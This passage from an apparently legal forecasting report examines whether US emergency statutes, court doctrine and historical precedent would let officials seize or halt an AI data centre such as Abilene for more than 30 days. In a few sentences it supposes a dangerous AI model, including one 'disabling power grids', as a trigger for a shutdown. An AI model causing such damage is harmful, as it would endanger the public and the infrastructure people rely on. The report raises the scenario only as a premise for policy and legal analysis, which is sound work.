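The Act gives these resolutions a fast track, but even that can take more than 31 days. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, and the full chamber has three more to vote. The second chamber then gets the same 18 days. If both used all their time, the resolution would reach the president after 36 days, and the president could still veto it. Congress could move faster, but either chamber can also vote to take longer, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *National Emergencies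 Act* that the statute does not explain how to count the deadlines. Each chamber must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but that would be far too late to stop a 31-day order.

If an emergency ended, the powers that depended on it would end too. The Act preserves "any action taken" before the end date, and government lawyers might argue that this covers a closure order. The better reading is that keeping a site closed means continuing to use the power, which the Act forbids after that date.

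### Foreign threats and foreign interests

Most American sanctions are based on the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (U.S. Congress, 1977), or IEEPA. The president can use its powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Each new threat requires a new declaration.

The president may then block, regulate, compel or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A ban on using the chips at Abilene would be a halt. The power to "direct and compel" the use of property might even support an order about what the chips must run, which would amount to a seizure of control. Taking ownership is much harder, because IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has come under foreign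 attack. Even then, it covers only the property of foreigners who took part or helped, which excludes Oracle's chips.

An IEEPA order can last as long as the emergency behind it, which the president can renew every year. Since 2001, officials have also been able to block property while they investigate, with no stated deadline, so such a block could also last more than 30 days.

IEEPA is hard to use on a US-owned data centre because the threat must be foreign and a foreign party must have some interest in the property. If officials feared that Chinese spies were about to steal a model's weights, the threat would be foreign. They would have some evidence, because US agencies have warned that state-sponsored hackers are already placing themselves inside critical infrastructure networks, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to data centre developers. But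 if officials feared the model itself, and an American company had trained it in Texas, the threat would be domestic and IEEPA would not apply.

A foreign interest would be easier to find. WilmerHale tells developers to check their foreign investors, joint-venture partners, suppliers and customers, and a campus with as many layers of finance as Abilene could easily have some of these. The government would argue that "any interest" should be read literally. Oracle would answer that a foreign fund's stake in the landlord is not an interest in Oracle's chips. It could add that foreigners hold shares in almost every large American company, so the government's reading would let a president close nearly any of them. It could also cite the Supreme Court's ruling that the same Act does not authorize tariffs.

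IEEPA also has exceptions. The president may not use it to regulate, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of information and informational materials in any format. A developer could argue that a model's answers to a user in France are informational materials. That argument might protect some of its service to foreign users, but it would do little to protect a training run. The exception for informational materials also doesn't cover certain exports that the government already controls on security grounds.

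### Closing a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) is the only one of these statutes that expressly lets the president close a facility. It has separate rules for radio and wire. The president can use the radio power in section 706(c) after proclaiming almost any national emergency, but it covers only radio stations and certain devices useful for navigation. At a data centre, that would include an antenna or two but not the AI chips.

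The president can use the wire power in section 706(d) only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war" involving the United States. That proclamation needs no vote in Congress, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Communications Act does not define war. Matthew Conaty's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, adds that cyberwarfare makes the word even harder to define, and that the few old court decisions defer heavily to the president. A president who wanted to use the section could cite the conflict with Iran or a serious foreign cyberattack.

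Once section 706(d) applies, the president may close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. Closure would count as a halt and government control as a seizure. The owner gets just compensation for government use or control. If the owner rejects the president's figure, the government pays 75% of it and the owner can sue for the rest. The section provides no compensation for a closure, which might make closing a site look cheaper than running it.

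These measures can last until six months after the war or threat of war ends. Congress can set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. But the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes of this general kind in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so a president might ignore such a resolution.

It is hard to say whether an AI data centre is a facility for wire communication. The *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable between the points of origin and reception. The definition also covers all facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", including the receipt and delivery of messages.

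Those words give the government a reasonable argument that the section covers a data centre, since its servers receive users' requests and send back answers by cable. Others have read the section broadly. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), warned that it could let a president shut down internet service, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to restrict the power, reports that many people regard section 706(d) as an internet "killswitch".

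The company would reply that the statute covers the transmission of messages between endpoints, and that a data centre is an endpoint whose cables serve its computing. It would add that if a cable connection were enough, every bank and hospital in the country would be a wire station. The same subsection lets the president suspend the FCC's rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress had in mind the telephone and telegraph businesses the FCC regulated. The U.S. Congress report on the 1942 bill that added the wire power supports this reading, since it presents the bill as a replacement for a lapsed First World War power over wire and radio systems.

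The government's argument is stronger than the company's for the network equipment that connects the building to the internet, but weaker for the chips, especially during training, when they may exchange almost no data with the outside world. Closing only the network equipment would not stop a training run, but it could idle a site that only answers users. If at least 90% of the compute there stayed idle for 31 days, the closure would meet the strict test for a halt.

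Section 706(a), a milder power, lets the president order carriers to put essential communications ahead of others during a war. Conaty worries that a president could use it to slow connections to the data centres behind disfavoured platforms, but that would not count as a halt.

### Taking a plant after a refused order

The two plant-possession powers let the president take over a plant if the government orders something for the military and the company refuses or fails to supply it. They are much harsher than the DPA, under which the government can prosecute a company for refusing an order but cannot take over its plant.

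The peacetime version comes from the Selective Service Act, the draft law, and is now 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*. It requires no war or emergency. It applies when the president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials". Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the government's atomic energy work. The government must tell the company which law the order rests on, and the company must put the order ahead of its other work. The Pentagon therefore could not send Oracle an ordinary DPA order and, after a refusal, claim that the order had rested on this stronger statute.

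If the company refuses, the president may take immediate possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" belonging to it and use it to produce what the government needs. A dispute over price is no defence, because the company must deliver first and settle the price later. The government pays rent for the plant, and the statute sets no date for giving it back. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison.

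For any order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either chamber can disapprove. *Chadha* puts that veto in doubt too, but the wait would remain. An order for a whole frontier site would pass the limit within days. If Oracle had to recover Abilene's $31.2 billion capital cost over five years, that alone would come to about $17 million a day, and the order would exceed $25 million on its second day. Long recesses pause the 60-day count and a final adjournment ends it, so a notice sent now would lapse when Congress changes in January. A new notice then would allow an order in March at the earliest, which still leaves plenty of time before 2028.

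A small order would avoid the wait. Read literally, the statute lets a president place a $20 million order and, if the company refuses, take a $31 billion facility. A court might well refuse to allow that, particularly if the order seemed designed to provoke the company into declining it. But the risk of seizure gives a company a strong reason to fill a small military order, even one it thinks unlawful, and dispute it afterwards.

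The president can take possession only of facilities "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. If OpenAI refused an order, the president could not take Oracle's chips at Abilene in response. The government would first have to place an order with Oracle, which has less reason to refuse.

The main obstacle is that the power covers "articles or materials", while Oracle sells chip time, which is a service. The DPA names services as well as materials, so Congress knew how to include services when it wanted to. The government could try ordering a finished product instead, such as a trained model delivered on drives, and call the drives an article. It could also cite the rule that a facility counts as capable of producing an article if the president finds that it could easily convert to making or furnishing it. But the government would still need to show that Congress had authorised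 buying that product exclusively for the military, which would be difficult for a general-purpose model that civilians also use.

The wartime version, *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. 4882), drops several of these conditions. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent", and Congress need not have declared war. The president can act through the head of any department, because in 1994 Congress removed a restriction to the Secretary of Defense. The statute sets no dollar limit or waiting period, and Congress need not have authorised the particular purchase. It also sets no end date for a possession, but it provides for making products needed in war or when war is imminent, which implies that the government should return the plant afterwards.

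However, it lets the government take a narrower range of property. The plant must be equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be easy to convert to that use in the department head's opinion. The government would have to argue that training a model is manufacturing and that the model is a military supply. That argument is less far-fetched than it would have been ten years ago, and a judge might hesitate to second-guess a defence secretary during an actual war. But a company could fairly argue that renting out computation is not manufacturing.

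Refusing a military order could lead to federal possession of a data centre, but this depends mostly on whether the order is valid. A company can also avoid possession by complying under protest, as Charlie Bullock expects a developer would under the DPA. Neither statute would help a president who wanted to shut a site down, because both allow possession for the purpose of production.

A seizure under the Selective Service Act would fail the legal-authority condition in both the strict and the loose criteria, because the Act does not require a finding of emergency, threat of war or war. The answer would be no even if soldiers occupied the Abilene data centre. Readers who disagree with this exclusion could reasonably add the Act to the list of qualifying powers, but the obstacles to using it are large enough that the forecast would barely change.

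### Emergency electricity orders

The Energy Secretary can use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act during any war in which the United States is engaged, or after finding that an emergency exists. Under the statute, the emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The secretary can act without notice, a hearing or a presidential declaration. The department's orders mention President Trump's energy emergency, but the secretary makes a separate finding in each order, so the power would remain if Congress ended the president's emergency.

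The energy secretary may require temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity would best meet the emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes this as a power designed for wartime and sudden emergencies, though the department has lately used it to keep ageing coal plants open.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that one order in Texas applied for four hours on each of two days in September 2023, while the department extended others for more than a year. An order that may conflict with environmental rules expires within 90 days, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. These limits would allow a 31-day order.

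The section gives no express power to cut off anyone's electricity. A data centre's lawyers would argue that generating, delivering and transmitting all mean getting electricity to people. The government could answer that in a shortage, deciding where to deliver power also means deciding who goes without. That argument is fair for a few hours of rationing, but weak for cutting off a single AI company for a month while neighbouring factories keep running.

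Officials might have more success targeting the site's own generators. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, a backup-generator order for Texas in January 2026, applied whether or not the generators were connected to the grid. E&E News' *Energy Department extends emergency orders for PJM, Duke Energy* reported similar authority for Duke Energy. A more aggressive order could require the gas plant at Abilene to send its output to the grid while the grid operator stopped supplying the campus. The chips would then lose power, although on paper the order would look like an ordinary demand for generation.

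None of the 2026 orders came close to that. PJM's stated aim in May was to spare homes from power cuts, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). The section even makes it easier for a site to stay on, because a company is not liable for breaking an environmental rule to comply with an order. A data centre could therefore run its diesel generators for longer than its permits normally allow.

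### Export controls and supply-chain rules

Export-control and supply-chain laws have already affected AI companies, most visibly in the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials can use these laws without the president declaring or finding an emergency, so they are not strictly emergency powers. WilmerHale treats export controls as one of the standing federal requirements that a data centre developer should plan for, alongside government review of foreign investment.

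Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and supply-chain rules restrict what the government or its contractors may buy and from whom. Either could cost a developer so much business that some of its chips went idle, but neither normally gives officials the authority to run or close a data centre.

Some standing programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), including the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which limits foreign access to sensitive American data. Whether an order meets the forecast's legal-authority condition therefore depends on the statute behind it. An order that officials labelled an export control could meet the condition if they defended it in court under IEEPA.

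### Powers to seize, halt and redirect

A president who wanted a halt would find IEEPA the most usable of these powers if the danger really did come from abroad, and section 706(d) the most direct if war threatened. Section 706(d) also has the clearest wording for a seizure, though it may not cover the chips. The plant-possession powers clearly allow the government to take possession, but computing may fall outside them. In the table, "redirecting" means deciding whose orders, messages or electricity come first while the owner keeps running the site. The last column applies the legal-authority condition from the strict and loose criteria.

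| Power | Seize | Halt | Redirect | Time limit | Counts as legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | No | No | No | One year, renewable | Only through another statute |
| IEEPA | Ownership no, control arguable | Yes, if the threat and an interest in the property are foreign | Arguable, on the same conditions | None beyond the life of the emergency | Strict and loose |
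| Section 706 | Yes, if the site is a wire facility | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for communications during a war | For wire facilities, six months after the war or threat ends | Strict and loose |
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Yes, after refusal of a valid military order | No | Yes, for military articles | None stated | Neither |
| Title 10, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | Yes, after refusal, in war or when war is imminent | No | Yes, for military products | None stated | Strict and loose |
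| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | No | Doubtful | Yes, for electricity | Temporary; 90 days, renewable, if environmental rules conflict | Loose only |
| Export-control and supply-chain laws | No | Only indirectly | No | Depends on the order | Neither, unless the order rests on IEEPA |

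## What the courts would allow, and how fast

An unlawful seizure or halt could still last more than 30 days if the order stayed in force while judges decided whether it was valid. President Truman held most of the American steel industry for 55 days in 1952 before the Supreme Court ruled against him. President Trump's worldwide emergency tariffs lasted more than ten months.

### The steel seizure of 1952

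During the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract, and the union called a nationwide strike for just after midnight on 9 April 1952. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) reproduces the order. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills for the government, and the companies could still pay dividends.

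Truman had other legal options. The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and he blamed the companies more than the union. The Selective Service Act let him take a plant whose owner had failed to fill a military order. The Defense Production Act (DPA) then also let him requisition property, but the government's lawyers called this power "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. They admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either seizure law and relied instead on his inherent powers under the Constitution.

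The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Their lawyers went to a judge's home within half an hour of Truman's broadcast, but the next day another judge refused them a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that blocks an act until a fuller hearing. On 30 April, day 22 of the seizure, Judge David Pine issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks an act while the lawsuit continues. The steelworkers walked out within minutes. The court of appeals voted five to four the same day to suspend the injunction. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and left the mills under government control, but barred any wage increase until it ruled. It heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, and he returned the mills immediately.

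The seizure was therefore unlawful, but it still lasted 55 days, even though the courts moved unusually fast. That is well over this forecast's 30-day threshold. Even if the count had restarted after Pine's injunction, it would have reached 31 full days on 31 May. But an exact repeat at a data centre would fail the forecast's legal-authority condition, because Truman did not rely on a statute. A president today would almost certainly cite one, if only because Truman lost his case.

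### Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court held that the president's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supplied it. Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. The president's power is weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided ways to obtain plants and handle strikes, and Truman had bypassed them.

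The table applies these categories to a data centre, calling them "authorised", "silent" and "opposed".

| Authority | Seizure | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Authorised if the owner keeps running the site for a real defence use; probably opposed if officials take possession | Authorised if "allocate" includes closing a site; otherwise silent or opposed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Control arguably authorised if the threat and an interest in the property are foreign; taking ownership of American chips opposed | Authorised on the same conditions; otherwise probably opposed |
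| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Authorised in a war or threat of war if the site is a wire facility; otherwise probably opposed | The same |
| Plant-possession laws | Authorised after a company refuses a valid order; otherwise opposed | Probably opposed, because Congress allowed possession only for production |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Silent or opposed | Authorised only if directing electricity includes withholding it |
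| The Constitution alone | Opposed, as in 1952 | Silent at best |

Most of these entries depend on how a judge reads a statute, so the categories alone do not settle much. Jackson wrote that a seizure authorised by Congress would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions", but if a company showed that the statute did not apply, the order could fall from the strongest category to the weakest, because Congress had evidently considered the power and limited it.

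It is harder to predict how courts would treat a shutdown over a dangerous model, because Congress has never passed a law about such shutdowns. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952, one reason was that Congress had rejected an amendment five years earlier that would have allowed seizures. If Congress voted down Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a company could make the same argument. The argument would be much weaker if the bill never came to a vote.

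Some of the justices who ruled against Truman suggested that a president might have more power in a worse emergency. Justice Tom Clark thought that where Congress had set no procedure, the president's power depended on how serious the emergency was. Justice Harold Burton said the steel strike was not comparable to an imminent invasion or attack. If a model were disabling power grids, a judge might well accept a short halt on that basis. Such a halt would not count for this report's question if it rested on the Constitution alone.

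The law firm Jones Walker argues that forcing a developer to remove safety controls from its product raises *Youngstown* questions that forcing it to supply the product as it is does not. An order for chip time would not raise those questions.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. Judges are especially suspicious when officials claim a sweeping new power under an old statute. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block a pandemic vaccine mandate and the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt.

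On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump's emergency tariffs, holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The president had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that regulating something does not normally include taxing it. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of his opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

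A data centre company would cite the Supreme Court's ruling on the IEEPA tariffs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected the idea that emergency statutes are exempt from the major questions doctrine, and they counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose any in half a century. The company could similarly argue that the DPA's allocation power has been little used, and that no president has used it to shut down an AI site.

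But the ruling helps the company less than it appears to. The Court stressed that taxation belongs to Congress, and an order to idle chips raises no revenue. It also treated "compel", "prohibit" and IEEPA's other verbs as distinct powers that the president has, and officials who blocked the use of a site because of a foreign threat would be using one of them. The passage that helps the company most describes the verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a description that hardly fits a Texas data centre serving American users.

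The ruling may even help the government in a DPA case. Roberts wrote that the Court had once upheld import fees under a different trade law partly because that law let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary", and that IEEPA has no such sweeping language. The DPA's allocation clause uses very similar words. They give the president wide discretion over how much to allocate, but don't settle whether switching off a site counts as allocation.

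Rozenshtein makes a similar distinction. He reads the DPA as a law that expressly lets the government direct the economy, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. But he thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. On that view, the doctrine is a minor obstacle to taking all of Abilene's compute for a military job, but a serious obstacle to closing the site because its model is dangerous.

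Whether the major questions doctrine applies also depends on the size of the order. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, infers from earlier cases that a cost of about $50 billion would trigger it. At the earlier estimate of $17 million a day in capital costs, closing Abilene for 60 days would cost about $1 billion. That seems too little to trigger the doctrine on cost alone, but a court could still find great political significance in the first forced closure of a leading AI developer's site. An order stopping all frontier training in the country would be a major question on any measure.

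The company also could not count on the six justices who ruled against the tariffs. Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and her liberal colleagues had read other broad emergency and safety laws generously, including the one behind the student-debt plan. Kavanaugh would exempt foreign-affairs statutes from the doctrine, and government lawyers would try to extend that exemption to national defence. A large defence order might therefore win votes from both sides of the tariff ruling, though a shutdown over a domestic danger would be much less likely to.

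Ward, who heads an industrial-base division at the Pentagon, also notes that there is almost no case law on the DPA, and that in 2024 courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of a statute just because it is reasonable. Courts would therefore give less weight than before to the Commerce Department's rule that a directive may prohibit the use of a facility. Truman's lawyers did not rely on the Act for the steel seizure, although Ward calls it the Act's most famous use, so *Youngstown* is of little help in judging how far a DPA order can go.

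### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Owners usually have to claim this payment afterwards in a specialist court, which can take years. An owner who can expect to be paid therefore has a weaker case for blocking the seizure now.

The government must pay for property it takes temporarily. In his *Youngstown* opinion, Justice William Douglas wrote that this applies even if it holds the property for "a week or a month". He cited *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), a case about coal mines the government took over during the Second World War to prevent a strike. The Court made the government bear operating losses that resulted from its decisions while it held Pewee's mine. He also cited a 1945 case in which the government temporarily took over part of a building that General Motors leased. The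 company could recover its costs of moving out, so tenants can have claims as well as owners. At Abilene, Crusoe, Oracle and perhaps OpenAI could all claim compensation.

The bill would be large but would not stop a determined president. At $17 million a day, 31 days at Abilene would cost about $530 million before any allowance for lost profit. The Defense Department requested more than fifty times that in DPA funding for 2027.

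A halt would probably cost the government less in compensation than a seizure, because the government would not be using the chips. The owner would have to argue that the restriction was so severe that it amounted to a taking, and courts are reluctant to accept this for temporary measures. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and the owners of gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War lost their claim. The prospect of paying compensation is therefore less of a deterrent to a halt than to a seizure, even though the government has a weaker legal case for a halt.

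Compensation also affects whether a judge will grant an injunction. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies did not need one because they could seek compensation later. The Supreme Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage would be hard to measure. A developer that lost two months of training while its rivals kept going could make a strong case that its own damage was hard to measure.

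### Free speech

A developer might also argue that training a model is a form of expression. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it does not cover hardware. The paper draws on a 1990s dispute over the export of encryption software, which left the status of code unsettled because it never reached the Supreme Court. A free-speech claim against an order restricting who may use a data centre's chips would therefore be weak.

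The claim would be stronger if officials ordered the developer to change what its model says, which Rozenshtein thinks would raise new First Amendment questions, or if the developer could show that the government was punishing it for its public criticism. A judge can act quickly on evidence of retaliation without first deciding whether model weights are speech.

### A challenge to an order today

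Suppose the Commerce Department orders Oracle to stop all AI work at Abilene for 60 days. Oracle complies under protest on day 0. Because the DPA shields Oracle from its customers' claims, OpenAI may have to bring the case itself. It files that evening in Texas, California or Washington, D.C., and asks for a restraining order.

The judge would probably hear both sides within two days and decide by about day 3 whether to grant a restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant these orders within days. An order normally lasts up to 14 days, though the judge may extend it, while the parties prepare for a fuller hearing.

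After that hearing, the judge would probably rule on a preliminary injunction between day 10 and day 25. The judge would consider whether OpenAI was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compared with the risk to the government, and where the public interest lay. OpenAI would have a strong case on irreparable harm. How that harm compared with the government's risk would depend on why the government wanted the site closed.

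If the judge blocked the order, the government would ask the court of appeals for a stay the same day. That court can pause an injunction within hours while it considers a longer stay, which might take another week or two. The losing side would then go to the Supreme Court, which could take another one to three weeks. The courts might therefore not decide whether the site can run during the lawsuit until between day 25 and day 50. A final ruling on whether the order was lawful would normally take months.

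The tariff case took far longer, even though the Supreme Court agreed to expedite it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), lower courts ruled against the tariffs but stayed their own decisions, so the government could keep collecting them. The Supreme Court ruled against the worldwide tariffs 324 days after their announcement.

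A company that sues over an order must also persuade a judge to block it, and then stop a higher court from reviving it, because suing alone does not suspend the order. Ward still worries that lawsuits could hold up an industrial mobilisation for months or years. The table shows when each scenario would meet the requirement of more than 30 days.

| What the courts do | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
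| Block the order on day 3 and never revive it | No | No |
| Block it on day 3 and revive it on day 10 | Yes, if it lasts through day 41 | Yes, if it lasts through day 39 |
| Refuse a restraining order, then block the order on day 20 for good | No | No |
| Block it on day 22 and stay that ruling the same day, as in 1952 | Yes, if it lasts through day 53 | Yes, if it lasts through day 32 |
| Rule against it on day 22 but delay the ruling's effect during the appeal | Yes, if it lasts through day 31 | Yes, if it lasts through day 31 |
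| Refuse to block it at all | Yes, on day 31 | Yes, on day 31 |
| Let 40% of the compute restart on day 5 and leave the rest idle | No | Yes, on day 31 |

The company's best chance is to get a restraining order in the first three days. If it fails, it needs an injunction within about four weeks, and that injunction has to stay in force. The outcome in the last row of the table is also quite likely, because judges often prefer to narrow an order. A judge might let the site answer existing customers' requests while keeping a disputed training run on hold, much as the Supreme Court let Truman keep the steel mills but froze wages.

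A company challenging a halt has one advantage that the steelmakers lacked. Its idle data centre loses money and time every day, and nothing obvious may happen when it restarts. The steel mills kept working under government control, and when Judge Pine blocked the seizure, workers immediately went on strike, which Truman had seized the mills to prevent.

### National security and secret evidence

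Judges are usually willing to decide what a statute means, but much less willing to tell a president that a threat is not real. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts could not review the declaration of an emergency. In 2008, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training, partly because it gave great weight to senior officers' views about military readiness.

Classified evidence would strengthen the government's position. IEEPA allows officials to show it to a judge without the other side present. OpenAI's lawyers might have to answer a claim about Chinese spies without seeing the basis for it, and arguments over access would take days while the site stayed closed. The lawyers would do better against a claim about the model itself, because OpenAI knows what its model can do and could offer its own tests as evidence.

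A judge would also compare the harm from each possible mistake. Keeping Abilene closed unnecessarily for two weeks would cost about $240 million in idle capital. Reopening it could do far more harm if the government were right about a catastrophic danger. Even a judge who doubted the legal basis might therefore leave the order in place until the injunction hearing, and an appeals court might leave it in place for longer.

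This deference has limits. Offshore-wind developers recently won injunctions against stop orders that officials defended on national-security grounds. A company facing closure would look for signs that the danger was a pretext, such as a rival being allowed to run a similar model or the Pentagon still using the model it called dangerous. Rozenshtein found such a contradiction in February, when the Pentagon described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel it to supply its technology.

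These considerations suggest rough odds that an order would survive the courts through day 31, assuming the president neither withdrew it nor settled. A very large defence order with a documented military use might have about an 85% chance. An IEEPA halt based on classified evidence of foreign espionage might have a 75% chance. A DPA shutdown over the dangers of an American model has about an even chance, and the odds would be much better if the model had already caused serious damage. If the order followed a public quarrel and the government offered little evidence of danger, the chance might be 30%.

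## How often the government has done this before

Presidents took over private businesses dozens of times between the Civil War and 1952, and officials closed most American gold mines for almost three years during the Second World War. Since 1952, no president appears to have seized a plant, mine or railway under the Defense Production Act (DPA) or emergency powers. Recent administrations have stopped large private projects for more than a month, but they used ordinary regulatory law.

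### Seizures from the Civil War to 1952

*Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967) lists 71 cases in which a president seized a business during a labour dispute. The first was Abraham Lincoln's seizure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad in 1864, according to Ragan's (1968) review of the book, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun*. Justice Felix Frankfurter attached another list to his opinion in the US Supreme Court's 1952 steel case. That list overlaps heavily with Blackman's but also includes seizures unrelated to strikes. It has 85 entries from 1861 to 1950, only 14 of them from before 1941.

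Presidents who seized a plant usually kept it for more than 30 days. Frankfurter's list includes 63 labour seizures from 1941 to 1950. Their median length was about 95 days, and 48 of them lasted more than 30 days. The government held the Toledo, Peoria & Western Railroad for three and a half years, but it gave a Cleveland electricity company back after two days.

Most of these seizures were meant to end or prevent a strike, which is an unlikely reason to take over a data centre, since relatively few people work in one once it is built. Closer comparisons are the companies that the government seized because it was unhappy with them as suppliers. In September 1918 the War Department took over two manufacturers, Federal Enameling & Stamping and Mosler Safe, after they failed to fill compulsory orders. In October 1944 the government seized Lord Manufacturing of Erie, Pennsylvania, which had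 refused to deliver goods at prices set by the Navy, and Navy officials ran the company for ten months. That dispute somewhat resembles the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over contract terms, but the government seized Lord during a world war, under a law written for such refusals.

The most controversial wartime seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with 600 stores and 78,000 employees. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes how the retailer's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the wartime labour board. President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago facilities on 25 April 1944. Two days later Avery would not leave his office, so soldiers carried him out, and newspapers across the country printed the photograph. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The government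 returned the company after two weeks.

Roosevelt seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities that December, after another strike. A district court ruled against the government, but an appeals court reversed. The seizure law covered plants equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and the appeals court held that production included handling and transporting goods. That court applied the law to a retailer during a major war, so a future court might apply a law about factories to a data centre. The government held the property for 295 days and returned it the day before filing its response in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed as moot.

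The government sometimes used wartime seizure powers after the fighting had ended. President Truman took over the country's bituminous coal mines on 21 May 1946, nine months after Japan surrendered, because a strike had stopped production. The Interior Secretary negotiated a contract with the miners' union that raised wages, improved safety and set up a welfare and retirement fund. The government kept the mines for 405 days, until the end of June 1947.

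### Since the steel case

During the Korean War, Truman also held most of the country's railways for 21 months. He returned them in May 1952, ten days before the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers concluded in *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974) that the ruling "marked the end of business seizures by the Federal government". There is no well-known counterexample in the half-century since, even though the United States fought in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and, this year, against Iran.

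The steel ruling was only one reason a president in 1960 had much weaker legal powers to seize property than Roosevelt had in 1944. The main wartime seizure law had expired in 1947, and Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953. The president's powers are still much weaker today than Roosevelt's were.

But the government has taken control of private companies under other laws. In September 2008 a federal regulator took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, under a law Congress had passed weeks earlier. If an AI crisis developed slowly enough, Congress might pass a new law for that too, and a takeover under that law might not meet this forecast's legal-authority condition.

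Officials have also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against a few American charities accused of financing terrorism. In December 2001, the Treasury Department froze the assets of one, the Holy Land Foundation in Texas, and the charity never reopened. The freeze was in effect a long halt under emergency powers. However, IEEPA fits a charity accused of sending money to a foreign terrorist group far better than it fits a data centre owned by Oracle or Amazon.

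### Closing the gold mines

The closest precedent for a halt is the wartime closure of the gold mines. In 1941 the United States began to run short of copper and other industrial metals, and soon afterwards of skilled miners. The War Production Board, which directed industry during the war, wanted gold miners to move to the copper mines. On 8 October 1942 it issued Limitation Order L-208, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958) reproduces in full.

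The order required operators of nonessential gold mines to close them as quickly as possible. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except the maintenance needed to keep the mines safe and the machinery in repair. The smallest mines could stay open if they kept production below a set limit. Owners could appeal on grounds of hardship, and wilful disobedience was a crime. The board revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after 996 days.

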